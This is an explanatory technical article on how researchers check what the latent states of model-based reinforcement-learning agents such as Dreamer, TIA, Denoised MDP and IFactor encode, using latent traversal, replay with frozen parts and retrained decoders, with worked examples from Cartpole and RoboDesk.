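# Checking what a learned reinforcement-learning state encodes with latent traversal and retrained decoders

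## What does a model-based agent learn, and what does it mean for its state to encode something?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts how the environment's state, images or rewards change when the agent acts. If the observations are camera images, the world model usually compresses each one into a vector of learned numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that vector will change.

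Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts well, without anyone assigning them meanings. Many different arrangements of the same information would predict equally well, so researchers have to work out after training what a particular number or group of numbers stands for. One way is latent traversal, which involves changing some of the numbers and observing how the image the model generates from them changes. Another is decoder retraining, which involves freezing the model and training a new network to generate images from one part of the latent state at a time.

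The phrase "world model" has other uses too. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that computer-vision researchers often use it for generators of video or 3D scenes, and language-agent researchers for text-based simulations of websites or social settings. They define its core as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The methods described here were developed around the reinforcement-learning version, in which an agent simulates possible futures before it acts.

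### One image's path through Dreamer

The standard example is Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and his collaborators have developed since 2019. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with the same settings (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025). Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced its successor, Dreamer 4, which still learns its behaviour by reinforcement learning inside the world model (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

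Suppose that a DreamerV3 agent drives a car and the camera delivers an image $x_t$. The agent already holds a memory vector $h_t$, which sums up the past. The encoder, a neural network, takes the image and the memory and outputs a probability distribution, from which the model draws a sample $z_t$. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state. Several other networks read this pair: a reward predictor estimates the reward, a "continue" predictor estimates whether the episode goes on, and an image decoder redraws the camera image. Once the agent has acted, a sequence model updates the memory, and a dynamics predictor guesses the next $z$ from the new memory alone, before the next image arrives. In symbols:

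$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sequence model:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{dynamics predictor:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{reward, continue, image:}\quad & \hat r_t,\ \hat c_t,\ \hat x_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The sequence model and the dynamics predictor together make up the transition model, which lets the agent practise without the environment. Dreamer starts from the latent state of a moment in its stored experience. The policy, a network that Hafner's papers call the actor, chooses an action. The transition model then produces the next latent state, the reward predictor estimates its reward, and the loop repeats. DreamerV3 imagines up to a horizon of 16 steps, and another network, the critic, estimates the reward that would come after that. The policy learns from these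 imagined trajectories. When acting in the environment, it chooses an action from $(h_t, z_t)$ without looking ahead.

The agent does not use decoded images to plan or to train its policy. PlaNet, the forerunner of Dreamer, used its image decoder as a rich source of training signal but not for planning (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*). *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) likewise describes DreamerV3's policy as training on latent trajectories, not pixels. A decoded image is therefore a by-product, though it may be a good guide to the information the policy receives.

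### What the loss pushes into the state, and what it pushes out

All the networks of the world model train together on one objective. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, write the original Dreamer's objective as a sum of three terms, which training makes as large as possible. Here $o_t$ is the image and $s_t$ the whole latent state:

$$
\mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[\underbrace{\ln q(o_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{image}} + \underbrace{\ln q(r_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{reward}} - \underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,q(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)}_{\text{predictability}}\Big]
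$$

The image term trains the state to encode whatever is visible. With a decoder like PlaNet's, it equals the squared error over all pixels, up to a constant. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours has 12,288 values, and the term weights an error in a billboard the same as one in the car ahead. A video playing across the background affects most of those values, while a ball a few pixels wide affects very few.

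The reward term trains the state to encode whatever helps predict the reward. Because the reward is a single number per step, predicting it can leave out information the agent needs. Fu and colleagues say that reconstruction captures too much information and reward prediction too little. In their example of a simulated humanoid, the forward motion of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing a good action may require the pose of the whole body.

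The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the encoder's distribution, which depends on the new image, with the transition model's, which does not. Detail in the image that the past did not predict increases the divergence, so training tends to remove that detail from the state unless it improves the other two terms by more than it worsens this one. A still background adds little to the divergence once the memory holds it, whereas flicker adds to it at every frame. The same term also trains the transition model to predict what the encoder will produce.

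DreamerV3 separates those two effects. Its loss, which training makes small, is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} &= \mathbb{E}\sum_t \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big]\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t))\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)\\
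\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The operator sg ("stop gradient") holds its argument fixed during the update. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ moves the encoder's output towards the prediction, with a tenth of the weight. Both terms switch off below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Hafner and colleagues explain that without this floor, the model could learn a useless solution in which the future is trivial to predict because the state contains nothing about the image.

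Some evidence suggests that the image term fills the state with irrelevant information. Fu and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated animal run, in the task Cheetah Run, using world models of half, normal and double size. Model size hardly mattered with a plain background, but with a complex one the agent did much worse and improved steadily as the model grew. Since the task was the same, they conclude that the background had used up the model's capacity. Scores are only indirect evidence of what the state contains, but the decoded images also support this conclusion, because Dreamer reproduced the background video and lost the animal's outline.

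### The two halves: a memory h and a random z

The PlaNet paper introduced the division of the latent state into $h$ and $z$, called the recurrent state-space model. Hafner and colleagues found in their experiments that good planning needed both halves. If every transition is deterministic, the model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. If every transition involves random sampling, the model has difficulty retaining information over many steps. In principle it could learn to set the randomness of some variables to zero, but training may never find that solution. In the car example, $h$ can keep track of a lorry that has left the camera's view, while $z$ represents the uncertainty about whether the driver in front will brake.

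$z$ was originally a set of continuous Gaussian variables. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 introduced the switch to categorical variables. The difference matters when changing a latent variable step by step, because a Gaussian variable can vary continuously, while a categorical one can only switch between classes.

Information about the current image can enter the state only through the sampled $z_t$, because the model computes $h_t$ before the image arrives. But $h_t$ carries information from earlier images, and the decoder, the reward predictor and the policy all take both $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input. Information about a slow-moving object can therefore be stored almost entirely in $h_t$. Someone who inspects only $z_t$ could wrongly conclude that the state does not encode the object.

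### Four kinds of information

Dreamer mixes everything it keeps into one undivided state. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups split the state into named parts. Distractors (visible things that do not matter for the task) cannot mislead the policy if they go into a part it does not receive. Named parts also make an agent easier to understand if the names correctly describe what each part encodes.

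Two properties define the usual scheme: whether the agent's actions affect a variable, and whether the variable affects the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, illustrate it with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and matters for the goal. A bird that the movement scares away is controllable and does not matter; the weather matters but is beyond control; and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task.) Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, sort the contents of a car journey in the same way for their model, IFactor:

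| | Reward-relevant | Not reward-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | the car's speed, position and direction | the music, the air conditioning, ornaments in the car |
| **Not controllable** | surrounding vehicles, the weather | remote scenery |

IFactor represents the task as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A variable is controllable if an arrow runs into it from the action of the previous time step, and reward-relevant if some path of arrows leads from it to a present or future reward. "Controllable" therefore means controllable within one step. A position that a body reaches through the speed it already had does not qualify, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for their simulated robots, so the table's classification of the car's position is less certain than it appears.

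Wang and colleagues' Denoised MDP defines "uncontrollable" more narrowly than IFactor does. An uncontrollable variable must evolve entirely on its own, neither influencing the controllable variables nor responding to them. If our driver cuts in, for example, other drivers have to yield or block, so their cars respond to the agent, though only indirectly. IFactor classifies those cars as not controllable, but a Denoised MDP cannot.

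### Three ways of splitting the state

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), the model of Fu and colleagues, separates information only by its relevance to the task. It runs two recurrent state-space models side by side, one for a task state $s^+$ and one for a distractor state $s^-$. Each state has its own decoder, which produces a full-size image. A small layer then computes a mask that blends the two images, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the value is 0.8, the final pixel is 80 per cent task image and 20 per cent distractor image.

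The main reward predictor takes the task state $s^+$ as input. A second predictor is trained to predict the reward from the distractor state $s^-$, while the distractor model is trained to increase that predictor's error, which pushes reward information out of $s^-$. By itself, this would allow $s^-$ to be empty and the whole image to be reconstructed from $s^+$, so another decoder is trained to reconstruct the entire image from $s^-$ alone. The policy receives only $s^+$.

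The balance is hard to get right. Fu and colleagues report that the distractor model can take over the reconstruction and leave the task state without what the policy needs. They had to choose the weights separately for each environment in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. *AD3* (2024) reports that the two states can swap roles when the distractors resemble the agent, such as shifted copies of it, which is a worse problem for anyone who trusts the labels. Wang and colleagues point out that the pixel mask suits an agent moving in front of a background, but not a shaking camera, which disturbs both at once.

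Their Denoised MDP has three parts, $x$, $y$ and $z$. (This $z$ is a part of the state and has nothing to do with the random half of Dreamer's.) The part $x$ depends on its own past and the action, $y$ on its own past only, and $z$ on everything:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a), \qquad p(y_t \mid y_{t-1}), \qquad p(z_t \mid x_t, y_t, z_{t-1}, a), \qquad r = r_x + r_y$$

One decoder takes all three parts as input. The reward is the sum of a prediction from $x$ and a prediction from $y$. The policy takes only $x$ as input and trains only on $r_x$, the part of the reward predicted from $x$. The argument for dropping $y$ is that it adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which action is best.

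These equations do not settle the split by themselves, since a model in which $x$ contains everything would satisfy them too. Wang and colleagues therefore make $x$ the expensive place to keep information. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,(\mathrm{KL}_x + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_z), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1,$$

so that with a small $\beta$ anything that can live in $y$ or $z$ tends to move there.

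IFactor gives each cell of the car table a part of its own, with its own deterministic and random halves. Write $s^{r}$ for the two reward-relevant parts together and $s$ for all four:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{controllable, reward-relevant:}\quad & p(s^{ar}_t \mid s^{r}_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{not controllable, reward-relevant:}\quad & p(s^{\bar a r}_t \mid s^{r}_{t-1})\\
\text{controllable, not reward-relevant:}\quad & p(s^{a \bar r}_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
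\text{neither:}\quad & p(s^{\bar a \bar r}_t \mid s_{t-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The reward-relevant parts can influence each other from one step to the next, as a driver and the surrounding traffic do, but the irrelevant parts cannot influence them. The decoder takes all four parts as input, while the reward predictor and the policy take only $s^r$.

Liu and colleagues also set a separate KL weight for each part. On RoboDesk, a simulated desk with a robot arm, the weight is 2 for the reward-relevant parts and 0.25 for the others, so storing background in the irrelevant parts again incurs a smaller penalty. In some environments they add terms that estimate how much information each part carries about future reward and about the last action. These terms increase that information in the parts that should carry it and reduce it in the rest. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each learned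 part is a one-to-one function of the matching true part, which they call block-wise identifiability.

| Model | Parts | The image comes from | The reward predictor reads | The policy reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | one undivided state | the whole state | the whole state | the whole state |
| TIA | $s^+$, $s^-$ | one decoder per part, blended by a mask | $s^+$ (an adversarial predictor reads $s^-$) | $s^+$ |
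| Denoised MDP | $x$, $y$, $z$ | one decoder for all three | $x$ and $y$, added together | $x$ |
| IFactor | four | one decoder for all four | the two reward-relevant parts | the two reward-relevant parts |

Liu and colleagues present IFactor as a correction of the Denoised MDP, arguing that a policy needs the reward-relevant variables it cannot control as well as those it can. The dispute is partly about words, because the surrounding cars respond to the driver, so a correctly fitted Denoised MDP has to put them in $x$, where the policy sees them. The objection applies when the fit is imperfect and some of the traffic ends up in $y$, hidden from the policy. Liu and colleagues also point out that the Denoised MDP's encoder takes the previous $z$ as an input when it infers $x$ from a new image, which could let noise into $x$.

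### Three senses of "encodes"

A sentence such as "this part encodes the position of the car ahead" can mean that the position is recoverable, so some function of the latent variables returns it. The usual test is a probe, a small model that researchers train on the frozen latents to predict a known quantity. Fu and colleagues made a comparable check for reward. During training, reward predictions from the distractor state were about as poor as always guessing the average, while predictions from the task state were good. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the distractor model was trained to make that same predictor fail, and a newly trained predictor might have recovered more information about reward.

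A probe can recover information from a part of the state that isn't there to hold it. For example, if a driver turns up the music on fast roads, a probe could read the car's speed from the volume, even though the volume has no effect on the reward. Liu and colleagues note more generally that an irrelevant part can predict reward merely because both depend on the reward-relevant variables of the previous step. Their definition of relevance therefore counts only what a variable adds once those earlier variables and the actions are known.

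The same sentence can also mean that the shared decoder, which was trained with the world model and receives every part at once, uses that part to draw the car ahead. Latent traversal tests this. If the drawn car keeps matching the real one, its position must be recoverable from the latent state as a whole. But a small object can enter the state through the reward term and still be missing from the picture, because it contributes little to the pixel error. A retrained decoder also produces pictures, but from only one part or a chosen combination of parts, so it tests what is recoverable from those parts.

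The sentence can also mean that the policy uses the information, so that a different position in the latent state would lead to a different action. TIA's policy never receives $s^-$, so how well a decoder reconstructs the background from that state has no bearing on what the agent does. Dreamer's policy receives the whole latent state, so the architecture alone doesn't show which parts the policy uses. To find out, researchers have to change the latents and watch the actions, or train new policies on some of the parts and compare their performance. Agents like MuDreamer, which learn without reconstructing images, act on their latent states even though no decoder has ever produced images from them.

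## How does latent traversal work, and what has it shown?

Latent traversal requires only a trained encoder and the shared decoder. Because only the chosen latent variables change, any difference between the decoded images must come from them.

### The procedure

1. Encode a frame. In a recurrent model such as Dreamer, the encoder also needs the frames and actions that came before, because the memory $h_t$ depends on them. The result is a latent state $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$.
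2. Choose one latent variable $s_i$, or a whole part.
3. Choose values $v_1, \dots, v_K$ that span a range.
4. Replace $s_i$ with each value in turn, and hold every other variable at the value the encoder gave it.
5. Run the shared decoder $D$ on each modified state.
6. Lay the images side by side and compare them.

In symbols, image number $k$ in the row is

$$\hat o^{(k)} = D(s_1, \dots, s_{i-1},\, v_k,\, s_{i+1}, \dots, s_n).$$

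In the driving example, one row might show the car ahead moving from the left lane to the right lane while the road, the sky and the dashboard stay the same. The researcher would then label that variable "sideways position of the car ahead". Researchers usually compare the images by eye, but subtracting one image from another makes small changes easier to find.

Latent traversal does not use the transition model. Each decoded image shows a single moment, so a row of them can't show speed or any other quantity that is not visible in a still image, however accurately the state encodes it.

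### Origin in variational autoencoders

The method comes from work on variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress single images and redraw them, with no actions or rewards involved. For each image, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent variable. A KL term in the objective pulls these towards a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied that term by an adjustable weight $\beta$, so that training maximises

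$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\ln p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is an ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ penalises the model more heavily for storing information about the image. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), this reduces the capacity of the latent bottleneck and encourages a more factorised representation, in which different variables stand for different properties of the scene. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, and traversal became a popular way to look for it.

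An unofficial replication, *disentangled vae*, trained a model on dSprites, a DeepMind dataset of simple shapes, and stepped each of its ten latent variables from −3 to 3. Five of them seemed to control horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation, with rotation apparently spread over two variables. The replication's table puts a question mark beside scale and one of the rotation variables, so some variables were hard to label even on this simple dataset. The encoder's variance was below 0.004 for these five variables and between 0.89 and 0.95 for the other five. A variance that close to 1 suggests that the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution whatever the image, so the variable carries almost no information. Researchers can therefore use the variances to choose which variables to traverse.

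Dreamer's KL term pulls the latent variables towards the transition model's changing predictions rather than towards a fixed distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The usual traversal range of −3 to 3 therefore has no special justification in Dreamer.

### Choices that change the result

For a standard normal variable, the range from −3 to 3 covers 99.7 per cent of the values, but actual latents may not follow that distribution, even in a VAE. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) describes VAEs in which some variables had a standard deviation far below 1. The researchers therefore took the smallest and largest value of each variable in a batch of 128 images and multiplied both by 1.5. If a variable runs from −0.2 to 0.2, its traversal then runs from −0.3 to 0.3. Ten evenly spaced values from −3 to 3 would skip everything the encoder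 produces and feed the decoder values it never met in training. Too narrow a range makes a variable that affects the output look as if it has no effect. In a world model, a cautious researcher can restrict the traversal to values recorded from real frames.

The starting frame matters because it supplies everything that stays fixed. A variable for the position of the car ahead may change nothing visible if the road in the starting frame is empty. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) addresses this by traversing the latent dimensions of its model, ALDA-DP, one at a time from several encoded images of a real Franka robot arm. It reports that one dimension seemed to correspond to one property, such as the position of a cube along one axis. A label is more trustworthy if it holds from several starting frames than if it was checked from only one.

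With a whole part, "step it through a range" is no longer a complete instruction. A part of 17 numbers is a 17-dimensional space, and a row of images follows just one line through it. The researcher can move one number at a time, move them all by the same amount, or blend the part's values from two encoded frames $A$ and $B$:

$$s^{\text{part}} = (1-\lambda)\, s^{\text{part}}_A + \lambda\, s^{\text{part}}_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

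Blending and moving one number at a time can give quite different results for the same part. Blending only shows properties in which $A$ and $B$ differ. Moving one number at a time can miss a property that the model stores twice, because the unmoved copy still gives the decoder the old value. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* notes that two separate dimensions may encode the same property.

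The choice of which traversals to display also affects how the results look. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) shows only the six most sensitive of ten latent variables for each method, which leaves out the rows that change least. The same paper reports no noticeable change from traversing one part of the latent space, $Z_{\text{recon}}$, and takes this as a sign that the other part had captured the relevant information. That may well be right, but the range of the traversal needs to be checked before a lack of change can support that conclusion.

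Categorical variables, like those in DreamerV3, have no intermediate values to step through. A variable with 32 classes has 31 alternatives to the current one, and the decoded images have no natural order because the classes have none. It makes sense to decode only the classes that the dynamics predictor considers reasonably probable given $h_t$. The memory $h_t$ is continuous and can be stepped through as usual. But changing $z_t$ alone may not move an object in the decoded image, because $h_t$ still encodes its old position.

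### The modified Cartpole

Liu and colleagues tried IFactor on Cartpole, a task simple enough to check by eye. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it upright. They added two distractors that don't affect the reward. The first is a second cartpole in the upper part of the image. Random actions drive it until its pole tilts more than 45 degrees or it leaves the screen. The second is a green light, below the agent's own cartpole, that the agent can make lighter or darker. Each action combines a direction, a force of 10 or 20 newtons and a change to the light, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible actions.

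The four parts had the following sizes, and the traversals moved the following things:

| Part | Random variables | Memory variables | What moved in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, reward-relevant | 2 | 15 | position of the cart |
| Not controllable, reward-relevant | 2 | 15 | angle of the pole |
| Controllable, not reward-relevant | 1 | 15 | greenness of the light |
| Neither | 4 | 15 | the distractor cartpole |

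The most interesting result is the separation of the cart from the pole. In the videos, the pole travels with the cart, yet when Liu and colleagues traversed the second part of the state, the pole tilted and the cart stayed where it was. The decoder had evidently learned to read the two from different parts of the state.

They also gave all four parts the same KL weight, 0.1. This is the setting they recommend when the aim is to recover the true variables rather than to train a policy that copes with noise. Storing information was penalized equally in every part, so the split can't be a result of unequal weights.

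The sizes of the parts, however, fit the expected answer fairly well. The light needs one number, and its part had one random variable. The distractor cartpole's full mechanical state needs four numbers (two positions and two speeds), and its part had four random variables. Each part also had 15 memory variables, so these sizes were not strict limits, but someone who didn't know the task in advance could not have chosen them so well. Liu and colleagues' description of the experiment doesn't give the range of the traversal or say whether they moved the random variables, the memory variables or both, so anyone repeating it would have to make those choices again.

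### Why the cart and the pole end up in different parts

IFactor counts a state variable as controllable only if the previous action affects it directly. Liu and colleagues argue that the force acts on the cart at the current time step, while the pole's angle responds one step later. The cart therefore counts as controllable, but the pole does not, because the action affects it only through an earlier state. In the everyday sense, the agent controls both, and both matter for the reward.

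This explanation fits the pictures, but it is hard to square with the mechanics. The standard simulation of Cartpole updates the cart's position $x$ and speed $v$, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular speed $\omega$, like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_t &= x_{t-1} + \tau\, v_{t-1}, & v_t &= v_{t-1} + \tau\, f(F_{t-1}, \dots)\\
\theta_t &= \theta_{t-1} + \tau\, \omega_{t-1}, & \omega_t &= \omega_{t-1} + \tau\, g(F_{t-1}, \dots)
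\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of a time step, $F$ is the force, and $f$ and $g$ are the accelerations of the cart and the pole. The force enters only the two equations for speed. So if the modified environment keeps this update rule, the action directly affects how fast the cart and the pole move, but it affects the cart's position and the pole's angle only one step later. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same delay for the positions of their simulated robots.

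We therefore wouldn't expect one-step controllability alone to put the cart's position in one part and the pole's angle in another. The sizes of the parts may have contributed to this split, since position, angle and two speeds don't fit into the first part's two random variables. The traversals can't show where the speeds are encoded. The separation may also be less clean than it looks in the images, because the R² scores indicate that each of these two parts carries some information about the other's contents.

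### Replaying a recording with one part frozen

A related method does not need a range of values. The researcher encodes a whole recorded trajectory and lets one part of the latent state vary as it did in the recording while holding the rest fixed. The decoder then produces a video instead of a row of images.

Wang and colleagues inspected Denoised MDP in this way. For their experiments they used a version with two parts instead of three: $x$ for everything controllable and $y$ for everything that evolves on its own. The three-part version took longer to train and sometimes did worse. Their appendix explains how they held the other part. They replaced it with a constant, which they picked for visual clarity and which was usually that part's value at one fixed time step $t_0$:

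$$\text{signal video: } D(x_t,\, y_{t_0}), \qquad \text{noise video: } D(x_{t_0},\, y_t).$$

In Denoised MDP's noise video, the frozen part still supplies content, so the robot appears but does not move. Wang and colleagues therefore ask viewers to attend to what changes rather than what is visible. TIA has a decoder for each part, so its signal and noise videos show the two images before the mask blends them. If the robot is absent from TIA's noise video or motionless in Denoised MDP's, that suggests the noise part does not track it.

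The moving part now takes only values that the encoder produced, and the viewer also sees timing, which makes flicker or a shaking camera easy to recognise. But $x_t$ and $y_{t_0}$ come from different moments and may never have occurred together, and the video can only show what happened in the recording. If the arm never touches a drawer, viewers can't tell whether the model encodes the drawer. To get varied behaviour, Wang and colleagues recorded a policy trained on the simulator's true state, with random perturbations added to its actions. They also selected which segments to show, aiming to present representative behaviour.

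The videos on Wang and colleagues' project page show what latent traversal can reveal in the DeepMind Control Suite. In a task without distractors, the ground texture moves in TIA's noise video, a sign that some of the robot's movement has leaked into the noise part. Nothing changes in Denoised MDP's noise video, as one would hope. In another task, TIA swaps the two parts, putting the robot's position in the noise and the background in the signal.

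Wang and colleagues connect this kind of failure with Reacher Easy, where an arm has to reach a randomly placed ball against a video background. TIA keeps reward information out of the noise part, but the reward depends on the distance between the arm and the ball. The arm's position alone predicts little about that distance, so TIA only weakly discourages encoding the position in the noise part.

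### The noisy RoboDesk

Wang and colleagues made RoboDesk, a simulated desk with a robot arm, a much harder test by adding a large television behind the desk. It plays ordinary colour videos, which also slide sideways. Three overhead lights jitter and flicker, the camera drifts on a smooth random walk, and another random walk distorts the sensor that measures how far the arm has pressed a green button. Pressing the button switches on a small light on the desk and shifts the television picture towards green. The agent earns reward for moving the arm close to the button, for pressing it, and for how green the television image is.

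Wang and colleagues sort the contents into the four kinds of information. They count the arm, the button, the desk light and the television's green hue as controllable and relevant to the reward. Blocks and other movable objects are controllable but irrelevant to the reward. The television's video and the sensor noise affect the reward but can't be controlled. The flickering lights and the drifting camera are neither controllable nor relevant to the reward.

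Liu and colleagues later ran IFactor on the same environment. Its controllable, reward-relevant part had 150 variables and each of the others had 50.

| Model | How the pictures came about | What the parts contained, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | ordinary reconstruction of the image | everything, in one undivided state |
| TIA | one decoder per part | no separation; the noise part captured nothing |
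| Denoised MDP | recording with one part frozen | signal: arm, green button, desk light, TV greenness; noise: TV video, camera, lighting |
| IFactor | latent traversal | reward-relevant: arm and green button; controllable but irrelevant: TV greenness; both irrelevant parts together: greenness and flickering light |

TIA's failure is plausible, since its pixel mask works poorly when the camera shakes, and the green hue and the video occupy the same pixels of the screen. But the pictures of Dreamer, TIA and Denoised MDP all come from the group that developed Denoised MDP. Wang and colleagues set TIA's weights by following the TIA paper's recommendations, but Fu and colleagues had found that these weights need to be chosen for each environment. More tuning might have improved TIA's result somewhat.

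IFactor's traversals support its placement of the arm, the button, the hue and the lighting, but leave open where it stores the rest, including the television's video and the camera. Liu and colleagues classify the video as affecting the reward and not controllable, so it belongs in one of the reward-relevant parts. Their label for the traversal of those parts mentions only the arm and the green button. None of their labels mentions the video or the camera, although both change a large share of the image.

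### Is the television's green hue part of the signal?

Denoised MDP and IFactor both classify the green hue in this environment as controllable, but differ on whether it is relevant to reward. In Denoised MDP, Wang and colleagues count it as relevant, and their signal video shows it changing. In IFactor, Liu and colleagues count it as irrelevant, and their traversal shows it in the controllable, reward-irrelevant part of the latent state.

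The first view is the intuitive one, because the environment computes part of the reward from how green the screen is. Liu and colleagues admit that theirs looks odd. It follows from a test of relevance which they derive from their graph. A variable $s_{i,t}$ belongs to the reward-relevant state $s^r_t$ exactly when

$$s_{i,t} \not\perp R_t \mid a_{t-1:t},\, s^{r}_{t-1},$$

where $R_t$ is the total reward from time $t$ onwards and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". In other words, the variable has to add information about future reward once the last two actions and the previous reward-relevant state are known. The screen turns green because the arm presses the button. For someone who already knows about the press, Liu and colleagues argue, the colour adds nothing.

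However, IFactor originally defined relevance by the arrows in its graph, and an arrow runs from the greenness of the screen to the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the independence test, but only under faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. A switch that completely determines its effect breaks this assumption. If the press fixes the hue, the hue can lie on a path to the reward and still add no information beyond the press. The hue is then relevant under the original definition but not under the independence test, which is the criterion Liu and colleagues use.

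Training may also favor storing the hue in an irrelevant part of the latent state. The decoder needs the hue, and on RoboDesk the irrelevant parts have the lower KL weight, so storing it there reduces the KL penalty. This makes reward prediction little or no worse, because the reward predictor can infer the hue from the button.

In the two-part version of Denoised MDP behind the pictures, $y$ evolves independently of the actions, so anything that responds to the button has to go into $x$. The signal video would therefore have shown the hue even if the environment gave no reward for it. The video is good evidence that the model treats the hue as controllable, but it doesn't show whether the hue is relevant to reward.

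The two sets of pictures are therefore compatible. Both models correctly place the hue in a part whose transition model takes the action as input. The remaining disagreement is over whether "relevant" should include a variable that affects the reward but is redundant given the others. Pictures can't settle that, but the definition matters because a person who sees "reward-irrelevant" next to the greenness of the screen could easily conclude that the agent gets no reward for it.

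### Traversal in the world models of 2025 and 2026

Latent traversal originated with the β-VAE, and DisWM (*Disentangled World Models*, 2025) builds a β-VAE into a world model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues first train a video-prediction model on recordings without actions or rewards. They then train a world model on a new task, with an extra loss term that keeps its latents close to those of the pretrained model. The new task can look quite different from the recordings. In one experiment, the recordings show a two-link arm and the new task is MuJoCo Pusher, where a jointed robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. In both stages, a KL term pulls the latent variables towards a standard normal distribution, as in a β-VAE. There are only 20 latent variables, few enough to traverse one by one.

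In the pretrained model, one row of traversals changed the colour of a simulated cheetah and another changed the colour of a robot finger. In the Pusher world model, separate rows changed the object, the background colour and the colour of the arm. These labels came from looking at the images, since DisWM doesn't divide its latent state by control or reward.

The researchers deliberately varied the colours in the videos, so colour was one of the main things the latents had to record, which makes the result less surprising. They acknowledge that complex environments remain difficult, and they leave moving video backgrounds to future work, although the RoboDesk and Control Suite experiments above did include them.

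Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that this separation makes the agent learn faster. The traversals don't test that claim, but in another experiment, the agent learned more slowly on Cheetah Run when they removed the β-VAE terms from both stages. They also found that too small a weight on the term left the latents entangled and too large a weight spoiled the reconstruction, which is the same trade-off that $\beta$ controls in a VAE.

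*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) applies IFactor's four categories to a much larger model but shows no traversals. The paper starts from a trained world model with 350 million parameters that follows the Dreamer 4 recipe. The model's tokenizer, which consists of its image encoder and decoder, represents each frame as 64 vectors of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. That makes 4,096 numbers per frame, too many to inspect one row at a time.

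CausalDreamer keeps the tokenizer frozen and trains four small networks that recode its output into four equal-sized groups. Only the two "controllable" groups receive the action, and a reward predictor takes only the two "reward-relevant" groups as input. "Controllable" here means only that a group receives the action, which is a weaker claim than IFactor's. Every group is computed from the whole frame, and Jha and colleagues did not test whether the controllable groups capture what the action does.

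Another small network converts the four groups back into the tokenizer's format so the frozen decoder can still draw them, which would make it possible to traverse a whole group. Jha and colleagues instead tested the groups by changing the image. They rendered the same simulated episode twice, with identical states, actions and rewards but a different background, and measured how much each group of latents changed. The reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79 per cent of the change in the task of catching a ball in a cup, and 74 per cent in the task of turning an object with a robot finger. For comparison, they cut the tokenizer's own latent into four pieces of the same size. The corresponding pieces accounted for 44 and 46 per cent of the change, close to an even split.

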